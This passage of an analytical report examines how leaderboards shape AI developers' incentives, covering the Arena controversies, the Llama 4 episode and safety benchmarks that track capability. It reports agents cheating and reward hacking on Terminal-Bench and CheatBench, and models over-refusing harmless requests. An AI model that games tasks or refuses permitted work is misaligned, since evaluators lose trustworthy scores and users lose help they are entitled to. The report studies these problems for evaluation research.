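| | Real safety work | Score-specific work | Score | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, no ranking | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed budget, public items | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Fixed budget, private items | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
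| Growing effort, no ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Growing effort, public items | b | 2b | 5b | b |
| Growing effort, private items | b | 0.5b | 1.25b | b |

If a developer has a fixed budget, keeping test items private returns all its effort to real safety. If its effort grows, private items make the score much more accurate but leave the model exactly as safe as before. Private items may not always improve accuracy, though. In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction in most cases but widened it in a few.

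### What the assumptions do

The two halves of the example give opposite answers because of one assumption, which is whether doing more of one kind of work makes the other more expensive. Under a fixed budget, every engineer who drills the model on test questions is an engineer lost to real safety. When the costs are separate, the developer can hire a second team. Most companies are probably somewhere in between. To represent this, add a term kxy to the cost, where a higher k means that the two kinds of work compete more for the same people and computing power. The developer then chooses

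x = b(1 − 2k)/(1 − k²)

as long as k is below 0.5. At k = 0 this is b, as before. At k = 0.25 it falls to about 0.53b, and from k = 0.5 upward the developer does no real safety work, however much a point is worth. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion in general terms: the more the measured task competes with an unmeasured one, the weaker the reward for it should be.

The example also gives the developer no reason to care about safety once the ranking exists, though an unsafe model can lead to lawsuits and scandals. If each unit of real safety saves the developer w, then under the fixed budget it earns w + b per unit of real work and 2b per unit of score-specific work. The developer switches only if b is greater than w, meaning a leaderboard point is worth more to it than a unit of real safety. For many developers, b may be too small for that.

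The all-or-nothing switch comes from assuming that score-specific work has no diminishing returns. If the score were x + 4√y instead, the developer would use the easy tricks first and stop after 4 units of score-specific work, with a score of 14 and a true safety of 6.

Score-specific work can improve true safety too. Training a model on known harmful prompts may teach it to refuse some new ones. If each unit of this work also added 0.3 units of true safety, the fixed-budget developer would end up at 3 instead of 0, still far below the 10 it started with.

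Private items work in the fixed-budget case because they cut the return on score-specific work to 0.5, below the return of 1 on real work. If they had cut it only to 1.2, the developer would still have put its whole budget into score-specific work and ended up with a score of 12 and a true safety of 0. A publisher that keeps half its questions private might therefore get a more accurate score without changing what developers do.

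### Beating a rival or clearing a bar

A developer's incentives depend on whether buyers shortlist the top models or set a minimum score. So far we have ignored this difference and assumed that every point is equally valuable to the developer.

If the minimum score is 12, the fixed-budget developer needs two more points. It moves 2 units to score-specific work and stops, which lowers its true safety from 10 to 8. A developer already above 12 changes nothing. If the minimum were 25, the fixed-budget developer couldn't reach it even with its whole budget, so it would have no reason to try. A threshold therefore mainly affects developers just below it and gives nobody a reason to go far beyond it, even through real safety work.

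A rank has no such stopping point. If two identical developers both start with a score of 10, either can take the lead by moving one unit of effort to score-specific work. The other then moves two, and this continues until they are tied again at 20, with no true safety left.

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French-English language models, describes contamination as a game in which each developer decides how much test data to put into training. A developer's gain is proportional to how far its amount exceeds the average of the others, and it weighs this gain against direct costs and a risk of detection that grows with the amount. Adding more test data therefore brings the same gain whether or not rivals contaminate. If every developer contaminates equally, the gains cancel out, leaving only the direct costs and the risk of detection. A high enough risk of detection would remove the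 incentive to contaminate.

How hard developers compete also depends on what first place is worth. Haupt and colleagues analyze a contest between two equal developers, in which the higher score wins the bigger prize. The developers' effort depends on the gap between the prizes, not on their size. If chance moves each score by about one point (one standard deviation), an extra point of score is worth about 28% of that gap, and if chance moves it by two points, 14%. Both developers work equally hard, so chance decides the winner. The gap between first and second is large when buyers take only the top model. When buyers shortlist five, first and second are worth about the same, and developers compete to finish at least fifth.

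Chance can also raise a developer's rank without any work on the model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) describes how developers who want one of their models ranked first can enter several copies of it to benefit from noise. If luck moves scores by one point, the best of 10 identical copies will on average score about 1.5 points above the model's true level. Researchers have documented a related tactic on Arena. Entering copies can also help a model pass a threshold, but only if its true level is close to the threshold.

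Other things being equal, a ranking that combines many tests is harder to win by training on its tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures a leaderboard's robustness by the smallest share of its tasks that a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. That share depends on the competing models as well as the test, since a model just behind the leader needs fewer tasks than one far down the list.

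Thresholds have a different weakness: evaluators who expect score-specific work will raise them. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example that carries over to models. Suppose a model deserves to pass if it would score at least 50 without score-specific work, and each point added by such work costs the developer a third of what passing is worth. No developer will add three points, because that would cost as much as passing is worth. With the threshold at 50, models at 48 and 49 can pass without deserving to. If the evaluator raises it to 52, only deserving models pass, but the developers of models at 50 and 51 now have to do score-specific work too, wasting effort that could have gone into safety.

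### Which questions should count for more?

Most leaderboards weight every question in a benchmark equally. Haupt and colleagues adapt the multitask theory to ask what the weights should be if developers respond to them. For a single item, the best weight is

weight = value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

Value is how much society gains when models do better on an item. Improvability is how much performance a developer gets for its money, and noise is how much the result varies by chance. Risk aversion is how much the developer dislikes an uncertain payoff. For example, if value, improvability and risk aversion are all 1, an item with a noise of 0.25 should get a weight of 0.8, and one with a noise of 1 should get 0.5. A noisy item should get less weight because developers will hesitate to invest in improvements that chance could hide in the results.

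The researchers then estimated these quantities for public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The cheapest way to improve an item was fine-tuning on example answers for 50.3% of items, reinforcement learning (training by reward) for 35.4%, and more pretraining (the long first stage of training on text) for 14.3%. The median cost was about $8,500 for items in the fine-tuning group and $250,000 for those in the pretraining group. With equal weights, a developer would therefore concentrate on the items that fine-tuning can improve cheaply.

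Safety tests could have the same problem. If it is cheaper to train a model to refuse plainly worded requests than to withstand skilled attackers, developers will focus on the plain requests when a test counts every prompt equally. This is only an inference, because the study included no safety items. It also estimated costs on models with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and based value on what workers want AI to do, which leaves out safety.

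A more basic limit of the formula is that Haupt and colleagues count any expected improvement on an item as worth that item's value, so their theory can't distinguish a developer who makes a model safer from one who teaches it the answers. Better weights can direct effort to more important questions, but can't ensure that the effort makes models safer.

### Hiding the scoring rule

If developers work toward whatever raises their ranking, an evaluator could try keeping the scoring criteria secret. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service exams in 1830, so that candidates would have to study everything.

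Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when it helps to hide the weights used to score performance. One of their examples is the *U.S. News* ranking of law schools, which published its weights. Some schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise median admission scores, and by creating jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures. In their theory, an evaluator wants balanced effort on two tasks, but only the person doing the work knows which one is easier for them. If that person knows the weights, they will concentrate too much on the easier task. The evaluator can instead announce two sets of weights and choose between them at random after the work is done.

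Suppose a safety leaderboard tests models for over-refusal and resistance to attacks, and a coin toss decides which test gets 80% of the weight and which gets 20%. A model that scores 90 on one test and 50 on the other ends up with either 82 or 58. A model that scores 70 on both always gets 70. Both models average 70 over the two possible outcomes, so a developer who dislikes risk will prefer the balanced one.

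A drawback of random score weights is that people who dislike risk have to be willing to bear it. Ederer and colleagues show that disclosed weights are better if the evaluator already knows which task is easier, if the person being evaluated isn't risk-averse enough, or if balance isn't valuable enough. The second condition is a particular problem for rankings. In the coin-toss example, the lopsided model beats the balanced one half the time, so a developer who cares only about coming first has no reason to prefer balance. With a minimum score of 65, however, the balanced model always passes and the lopsided one passes half the time. Random weights therefore work better with a well-placed threshold than with a competition for first place. They also don't discourage score-specific work that raises both scores at once.

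Braverman and Garg randomize the verdict. In their example with a passing score of 50, the evaluator could pass a model at 49 one time in three, a model at 50 two times in three, and a model at 51 or above every time. An extra point then raises the chance of passing by at most a third, which isn't enough to justify the effort of gaining it, so developers have no reason to try. The evaluator makes some mistakes at 49 and 50, but honest developers waste no effort. Braverman and Garg subtract wasted effort from the accuracy of the verdicts, and by that measure the random rule beats any fixed passing score in this example, assuming equal numbers of models at each score. A buyer might weigh the two differently, since passing an unsafe model can do far more harm than wasting a developer's time.

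The random rule is also hard to keep. Once developers stop inflating their scores, the evaluator would get more verdicts right by going back to a fixed bar at 50. Developers who expect this will start inflating their scores again. Randomness works only if the evaluator can commit to it, and a company that lost a contract because of a random verdict might well sue. Braverman and Garg suggest that a noisier test may be easier to stick with than a random verdict, and they show that noise can sometimes improve accuracy.

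For AI benchmarks, the most practical source of randomness is a hidden set of questions that changes between runs. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) connects hidden questions to randomness and generally favors hiding test content, but it also reviews results in which secrecy backfires. Developers who compare their scores can work out a good deal about a hidden test that never changes. An evaluator that doesn't know what developers believe about a hidden rule can also reach less accurate verdicts than if it had published the rule. The paper also distinguishes a secret threshold from one the evaluator hasn't set yet. A developer can try to guess the minimum for an A if it already exists, but has much less to go on if the evaluator will choose it later.

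### The case for a shared target

In the half of the worked example where effort grows, the developer does no safety work until the ranking gives it a reason to. This half may be the more realistic one for a neglected problem. A developer that never tested for over-refusal has no careful work on it to abandon, and a public score could prompt it to start.

A shared test also helps developers coordinate. Dave and colleagues call benchmarks among the most influential coordination tools in AI research, because a lasting benchmark defines what counts as progress and helps researchers decide what to work on next. Truong and colleagues credit public benchmarks with rapid progress and cite GLUE, a test of language understanding that models saturated within a year. Fast saturation alone is weak evidence of broader progress, since work aimed only at raising the score would also produce it.

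Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the case for rewarding a measured task gets stronger when doing it makes an unmeasured task easier. For example, a company that builds a large system for finding harmful answers, just to improve its score, can also use it to find faults that no leaderboard covers.

Some evidence suggests that developers work on their weak spots. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied Arena's capability rankings and found that developers improved more in categories where they lagged behind competitors, while keeping some of their own strengths. If the same happened with safety, a developer would improve most on the safety rankings where it was near the bottom. But the study measured both the lag and the improvement by users' votes on Arena, so it can't show whether the models got better or only got better at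 winning votes.

A shared target may be most useful while the test is new. Developers haven't yet learned the test's quirks, so work aimed only at the score may raise it less than work on safety itself. As they learn the format and the questions spread, work aimed only at the score becomes more effective and can overtake safety work as a way to raise it. Esposito and Zhang describe a similar decline, in which a test item gets worse at distinguishing between models as developers become familiar with it. Replacing such items costs money, and they argue that private test makers will spend too little on it because most of the benefit goes to other people.

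## What have capability leaderboards done to the way models are trained?

Capability leaderboards have mattered commercially for longer than safety leaderboards, so they show more about what developers do when a ranking is worth money. The main example is Chatbot Arena, the vote-based ranking from the company now called Arena. It opened in 2023 and soon became the standard way to compare chatbots. Developers have since tested dozens of private versions of their models on it, and Meta once advertised a high score from a version it didn't release.

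### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or calls a tie. Counting wins alone would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also rates players in sports and online games. It assigns each AI model a strength, written π, and takes the chance that model i beats model j to be

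P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Suppose model A has a strength of 4, B of 2 and C of 1. A should beat B in two out of three battles, and B should beat C just as often. A should beat C in four out of five, even if voters have never compared A and C. Arena estimates the strengths that best fit all the votes and publishes them on a logarithmic scale like the one for chess ratings, where doubling a model's strength adds about 120 points. A 10-point lead means winning about 51% of battles, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

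The method works if each score is an unbiased estimate of a model's strength, if a chain of battles links all the models, and if voters keep asking similar questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's policies undermined all three conditions.

### Picking the best of many versions

The researchers used records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

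Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and leaves those battles out of its published data. To identify these models, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked each unnamed model who had made it. Models sometimes answer wrongly, so the counts are approximate. The researchers found 27 private versions from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Arena's separate ranking for image tasks had another 16 from Meta. The startup Reka had one private version in the main ranking, and no university lab had any.

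A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best may find one that voters prefer, but it will probably also pick one that got lucky. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions vary around 1,200 with a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds random error with the same standard deviation to each measured score. The best measured score will then average about 1,228, with half of the extra 28 points coming from a better model and half from luck. If all 27 versions were identical, the best would still average about 1,220 through luck alone.

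The size of the effect on the real leaderboard is disputed. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Arena's *Our response* objects that these numbers depend entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that gain would shrink toward zero as new votes came in.

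Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the researchers mixed up luck with real differences between versions. Arena sees nothing wrong with gains from real differences, since helping developers find their best model is part of what a benchmark is for. The distinction is fair, and it means that most of a 50- or 100-point gain would have to come from versions that voters liked better.

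Cohere also tried the tactic on the live site. It entered the same small model twice without telling Arena, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer free to publish only the higher score gains 17 points without improving the model. Cohere's margins were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 21 points too high on average.

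Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059 on Arena, and nine other models ranked between them. The researchers had considered both versions good enough to release. Many developers end training with several candidates, each slightly better at different things, and have to choose one. A clear lead on Arena can decide the choice, in which case they release the model that Arena's voters prefer.

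The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favored a few large developers. Arena says that it published its rules in March 2024, that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a rule can apply to everyone but be known mainly to companies in regular contact with Arena.

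### The Llama 4 episode

Picking the best version helps users only if the developer releases it. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on Arena, which put it second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The wording was easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Willison first reported that Maverick itself was second, then added a correction after learning that Meta had released a different model from the one Arena had ranked.

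According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, some users who tried Maverick had already been puzzled by its rank because they preferred models below it. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released model to the ranking. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the first version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

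Style explains part of the experimental version's success. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, it fell from second place to fifth when Arena adjusted for features such as answer length and formatting. It still ranked high, so either it had other qualities that voters liked or it gave better answers to their questions.

The Maverick that Meta released wasn't a bad model. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many capability benchmarks into one index, and its *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch AI was tracking at the time. The index and Arena cover different models, so their ranks aren't directly comparable, but 15th place doesn't support the claim that customers were getting the second-best chatbot in the world.

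Nine months later, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account warrants some caution because he was leaving to start a company and criticized Meta freely in the same interview. But the main point was already public, since Meta had attributed the Arena score to a separate version in its announcement.

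The episode seems to have hurt the team more than it helped. Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*, reports LeCun's account that Mark Zuckerberg "basically sidelined" Meta's whole generative AI organization after Llama 4 flopped and the accusations spread. Because the models were poorly received, it is hard to say how much of this was punishment for the score. Still, a developer considering the same thing would now have to weigh the damage of being found out, and in theory that risk can remove the incentive.

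### Voters' questions as training data

Arena also gives developers prompts to train on. Each battle sends a user's prompt to two models, so developers whose models appear more often see more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in as many as 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka. A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt sent to it, but one whose model runs on another company's servers may have to ask Arena for the prompts, and Arena shares at most 20% of them.

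Arena says the paper undercounts open models, which made up 40.9% by Arena's own figures. The two sides differ mostly over which models count as open. The 8.8% figure Arena disputes covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight models in the paper's published version brings the total to 38.6%. Arena also says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the largest companies happen to have many of them. That explains the imbalance, but companies that start near the top still get more data to help them stay there.

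Retired models get no new data. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. The retirement rate was 87.8% for open-weight models and 80% for proprietary ones. Retirement can also distort scores when users' interests change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, users gradually moved from one kind to the other. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because its score still reflected the old tasks.

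Arena voters repeat some questions from month to month, so a developer with plenty of recent data can train its model on some of what it will be asked, and on many similar questions. The researchers examined about 197,000 prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close matches.

To estimate how much this helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging the answers in place of human voters. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, to check other abilities.

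| Training examples from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that Arena data brings gains that don't carry over to other tasks. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because MMLU mostly tests what a model learned in pretraining, and a short round of fine-tuning on conversations is unlikely to raise the score much. Testing writing or coding on prompts from outside Arena would have been more informative. There is also little sign of harm, since the copy trained on the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points on MMLU, less than the copy trained on 30% Arena data lost.

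Arena objects that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because it uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that a model tuned for one will gain as much on the other. GPT-4o may rate some answers higher than human voters would, and the tuned copies may have learned to produce those answers.

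We can only infer whether large developers train this way, because no developer's training records are public. They have the data, and Singh and colleagues think they probably use it, at least to decide what to include in their training mix. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if early testing and data help developers tune their models to what millions of users prefer.

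### What Arena changed

Arena has since tightened several rules. In 2025, it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions of a model at once, it would label the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. The April 30, 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), applies a similar label to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but requires only "enough" new votes to remove it. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models.

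Other rules address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score published shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days.

But developers can still test several private versions and withdraw any of them, and Arena still sends them the conversations to help improve their models. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. New votes correct for a lucky score, so the label deals with the part of the problem that Arena acknowledges. But new votes don't undo what a developer learns about voters' tastes by testing 27 versions on them.

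### Cheating on agent benchmarks

Leaderboards for agents have a different problem, because an agent can act on the computer where the test runs. Terminal-Bench ranks agents by how well they complete practical tasks in a controlled computing environment. Its organizers say a high rank gives developers credibility and can help users choose which agent to adopt.

In September 2025 an entry that seemed to qualify for first place turned out to have used longer time limits than the rules allowed. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes this as a good-faith mistake. The developer resubmitted its agent with the correct limits and came first again, which suggested that the extra time hadn't decided the result.

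The organizers later found more serious violations. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that they removed two entries whose developers had given their agents forbidden help with specific tasks, though one developer said it was an accident. One was the agent that had regained first place in 2025. The organizers also changed some of a third agent's successes to zeros. Developers must now submit a full record of every successful run, and an AI judge checks the records for signs that the agent found a loophole instead of doing the task.

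The update separates cheating by a developer from reward hacking, in which the model finds a way to pass without showing the skill the task is meant to test. A developer can therefore get an inflated score without meaning to. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current agents assignments that called for honest work but left an opportunity to cheat. The cheating rate, averaged over ten kinds of task, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Telling agents not to cheat often helped but didn't reliably stop them.

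The researchers connect this behavior to reinforcement learning, which can reward shortcuts as well as honest work. They found that earlier models cheated less even when they noticed an opportunity. This doesn't show that leaderboards are to blame, since developers would use reinforcement learning without them. But an agent's score is hard to interpret unless someone has checked how the agent got it. NIST expects the problem to grow if more capable models also become better at finding new ways to cheat.

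### Have rankings also made models better?

Branford and Kraft argue in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the prestige of leading a ranking draws developers toward systems that can compete on it. Whether this produces useful skills depends on the test. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which either didn't define what they were measuring or relied on a disputed definition.

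Scores on a ranked test can't show on their own whether a model's skill is real. Solving a problem that had no known answer is stronger evidence, because the answer couldn't have leaked into the training data. Phan and colleagues note that systems trained with reinforcement learning have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of fluids. Developers had competed on mathematics benchmarks for years before that, and it is plausible that the competition helped. The result proves that the skill is real, but not how much of it came from the rankings.

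Recent models have also improved on a wide range of tests, and learning the quirks of one test would not explain this. The released Llama 4 Maverick scores 132 on Epoch AI's index, where the best model scores 173, and Maverick has dropped to 160th of 248 models. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require finding a new rule from a few examples, Maverick scored 0% and the best model 96%. The scores were 28% and 95% on SimpleBench, and 73% and 98% on difficult competition mathematics. However, developers can see and prepare for each of these tests, so they aren't strictly fresh.

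An audit of Terminal-Bench comes closer to checking whether a ranking holds when the test changes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, such as instructions that were too specific or checks that were too loose. After they fixed the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order barely changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. If the leading agents had ranked highly mainly because of the defects, the fixes should have changed the order more. However, the other 61 tasks stayed the same, and an agent that had found answers elsewhere could have kept its advantage.

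The Cohere experiment is also mild evidence of real improvement. On ArenaHard, a held-out test, the tuned copies became better at answering new questions of the kind Arena's users ask, at least as graded by GPT-4o. That would be useful to a company whose customers ask similar questions, but it would matter much less to a law firm with long documents, because Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters and its users lean toward software developers.

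These cases show that large gains in capability were real while rankings mattered a great deal, and they make it unlikely that developers mostly learned to game tests. But none of them compares developers who competed on a ranking with similar developers who didn't, so it is unknown how much slower progress would have been without leaderboards.

### What carries over to safety rankings

Picking the best of many versions should be even easier on a public benchmark for safety. A developer needs Arena's cooperation to test a private version on voters, but it can run HarmBench on its own computers as often as it likes. A lucky score may also last longer on a benchmark with fixed prompts, because a version that happens to handle them well will keep its advantage each time someone reruns the test. On Arena, new users bring new questions, so a lucky score drifts back toward the model's true level.

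Developers could also substitute a special version of a model, as Meta did with Llama 4, on leaderboards that don't use votes. For example, a developer could send a safety evaluator a model with stricter refusal training or filters than the one it sells. Evaluators can make this harder by testing the same service that customers use, as Artificial Analysis does with proprietary models. This concern is an inference from the Llama 4 case, and it applies mainly to rankings that accept models or results directly from developers.

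The problem of unequal access to data applies less to safety leaderboards. Most safety benchmarks consist of prompts that researchers wrote or collected, and developers don't keep receiving new ones by competing. Arena's safety ranking for agents may be an exception, since Arena took the dangerous requests from real users' conversations. Developers that have received many such conversations may have seen similar requests, although nobody has shown that this affected the results.

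The biggest difference is that a model gains points on Arena by giving answers that people like, and on most safety tests by refusing. Even a developer that cares only about its Arena rank therefore has to please users in some way. Too much tuning for votes might produce long, flattering or heavily formatted answers, while too much tuning for safety scores would produce over-refusal. Customers would dislike over-refusal, so developers have a commercial reason to stop well short of refusing everything. A developer that wanted to lead both kinds of ranking could teach its model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. It could also use different models for different benchmarks, as LeCun described at Meta.

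People would probably take longer to notice such a substitution on a safety ranking than they did on Arena. Users tried Maverick on their own questions within days of its release and wondered why it ranked so high. Few customers send a model the kinds of requests used in safety tests, so most wouldn't find out if the released model were much easier to misuse than the tested version.

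## Can a model score well on safety tests without being safer?

A safety score can mislead even if a developer sends evaluators the same model it sells and no test questions have leaked into the training data. The model may have learned to refuse requests that use certain wordings, rather than requests that could cause harm. Its score may have risen only because it became more capable. It may behave better when it recognizes a test, or it may be dangerous in situations that the test doesn't cover. Researchers have found evidence of each problem, mostly on individual benchmarks. Nobody seems to have measured how often these problems put the wrong model at the top of a published safety leaderboard.

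### Refusing by wording

Developers teach models to refuse partly by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals. These requests also contain harmless wording, such as a plea for help, which the model can come to associate with refusing. For *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers removed the harmful parts from such training requests and gave the rest to the trained models. The models still refused some of these harmless remnants, but less often as the researchers reworded the remnants to look less like the training requests. A model like this could do well on a test that resembles its training data without having seen any of the questions.

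*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares a small reasoning model with 7 billion parameters to two safety-trained versions of it, SafePATH and STAR-1. Both versions refused every harmful request stated plainly in a long text. They were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from scattered fragments, although the training helped there too. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% for the original to 41.2% for SafePATH and 36.4% for STAR-1.

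A leaderboard that counted only refusals of undisguised harmful requests would give both versions a perfect score, but a customer would get a model that refuses many harmless questions and can still answer a disguised harmful one. XSTest's harmless prompts all sound dangerous, so the model would refuse a smaller share of everyday requests than these numbers suggest. Larger models may also be better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones.

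Refusing more often doesn't reliably make a model harder to misuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds almost no correlation (−0.032) across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. If extra refusals came from greater caution about harm, the models that refused more harmless requests should have complied with fewer harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Llama 3 8B refused to create a website because it would feature "debatable content".

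High refusal rates also contributed to the Claude models' low harm scores in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). Over-refusal tests help expose this, but most score each prompt separately. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) groups prompts that mean the same thing and checks whether small wording changes switch a model from answering to refusing. Two models with the same over-refusal rate could differ a lot on this measure, and the one that switches more often would seem arbitrary to its users.

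### Scores that track general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks don't. They used principal component analysis to combine 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The resulting score captured about 71% of the variation between models.

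The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A negative correlation means more capable models tended to score as less safe. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers treated anything under 40% as low.

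| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Social bias | 76.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| HarmBench with three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing despite prompts written to defeat refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
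| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked capability. Such benchmarks make it easy to present capability gains as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". A developer could climb a ranking based on TruthfulQA just by training a larger model. More truthful answers are still worth having, but a buyer who had already looked at a capability leaderboard would learn little from the safety ranking.

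Their example of calibration shows how the two get mixed up. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, it works out as

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24, or 0.24. Another is right 90% of the time and always says it is 80% sure. It is less well calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure based on the first part alone.

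The jailbreak results support ranking models by attack success rate, as some leaderboards do. More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak, so a low attack success rate didn't just reflect greater capability. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have changed their safety training since.

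In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. They grouped benchmarks meant to measure the same thing and tested whether these ranked the models alike. Safety benchmarks within a group often agreed only weakly. This means one can't stand in for another, but it doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, since two tests of bias can cover different kinds of bias.

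Desai and colleagues also found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy are closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model, so a company could report progress on bias when its model has mostly become better at reasoning.

Tests for agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares how three benchmarks rank the same 18 models. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether they acted safely. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on AgentHarm, scoring 0.89 out of 1, but second to last on InjecAgent, scoring 0.32. On R-Judge, it recognized only 4% of the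 harmless records as safe.

AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, whether or not it refuses. An agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. This may partly explain why such a small model came first, although some other weak models did badly on the same test.

### When a model recognizes a test

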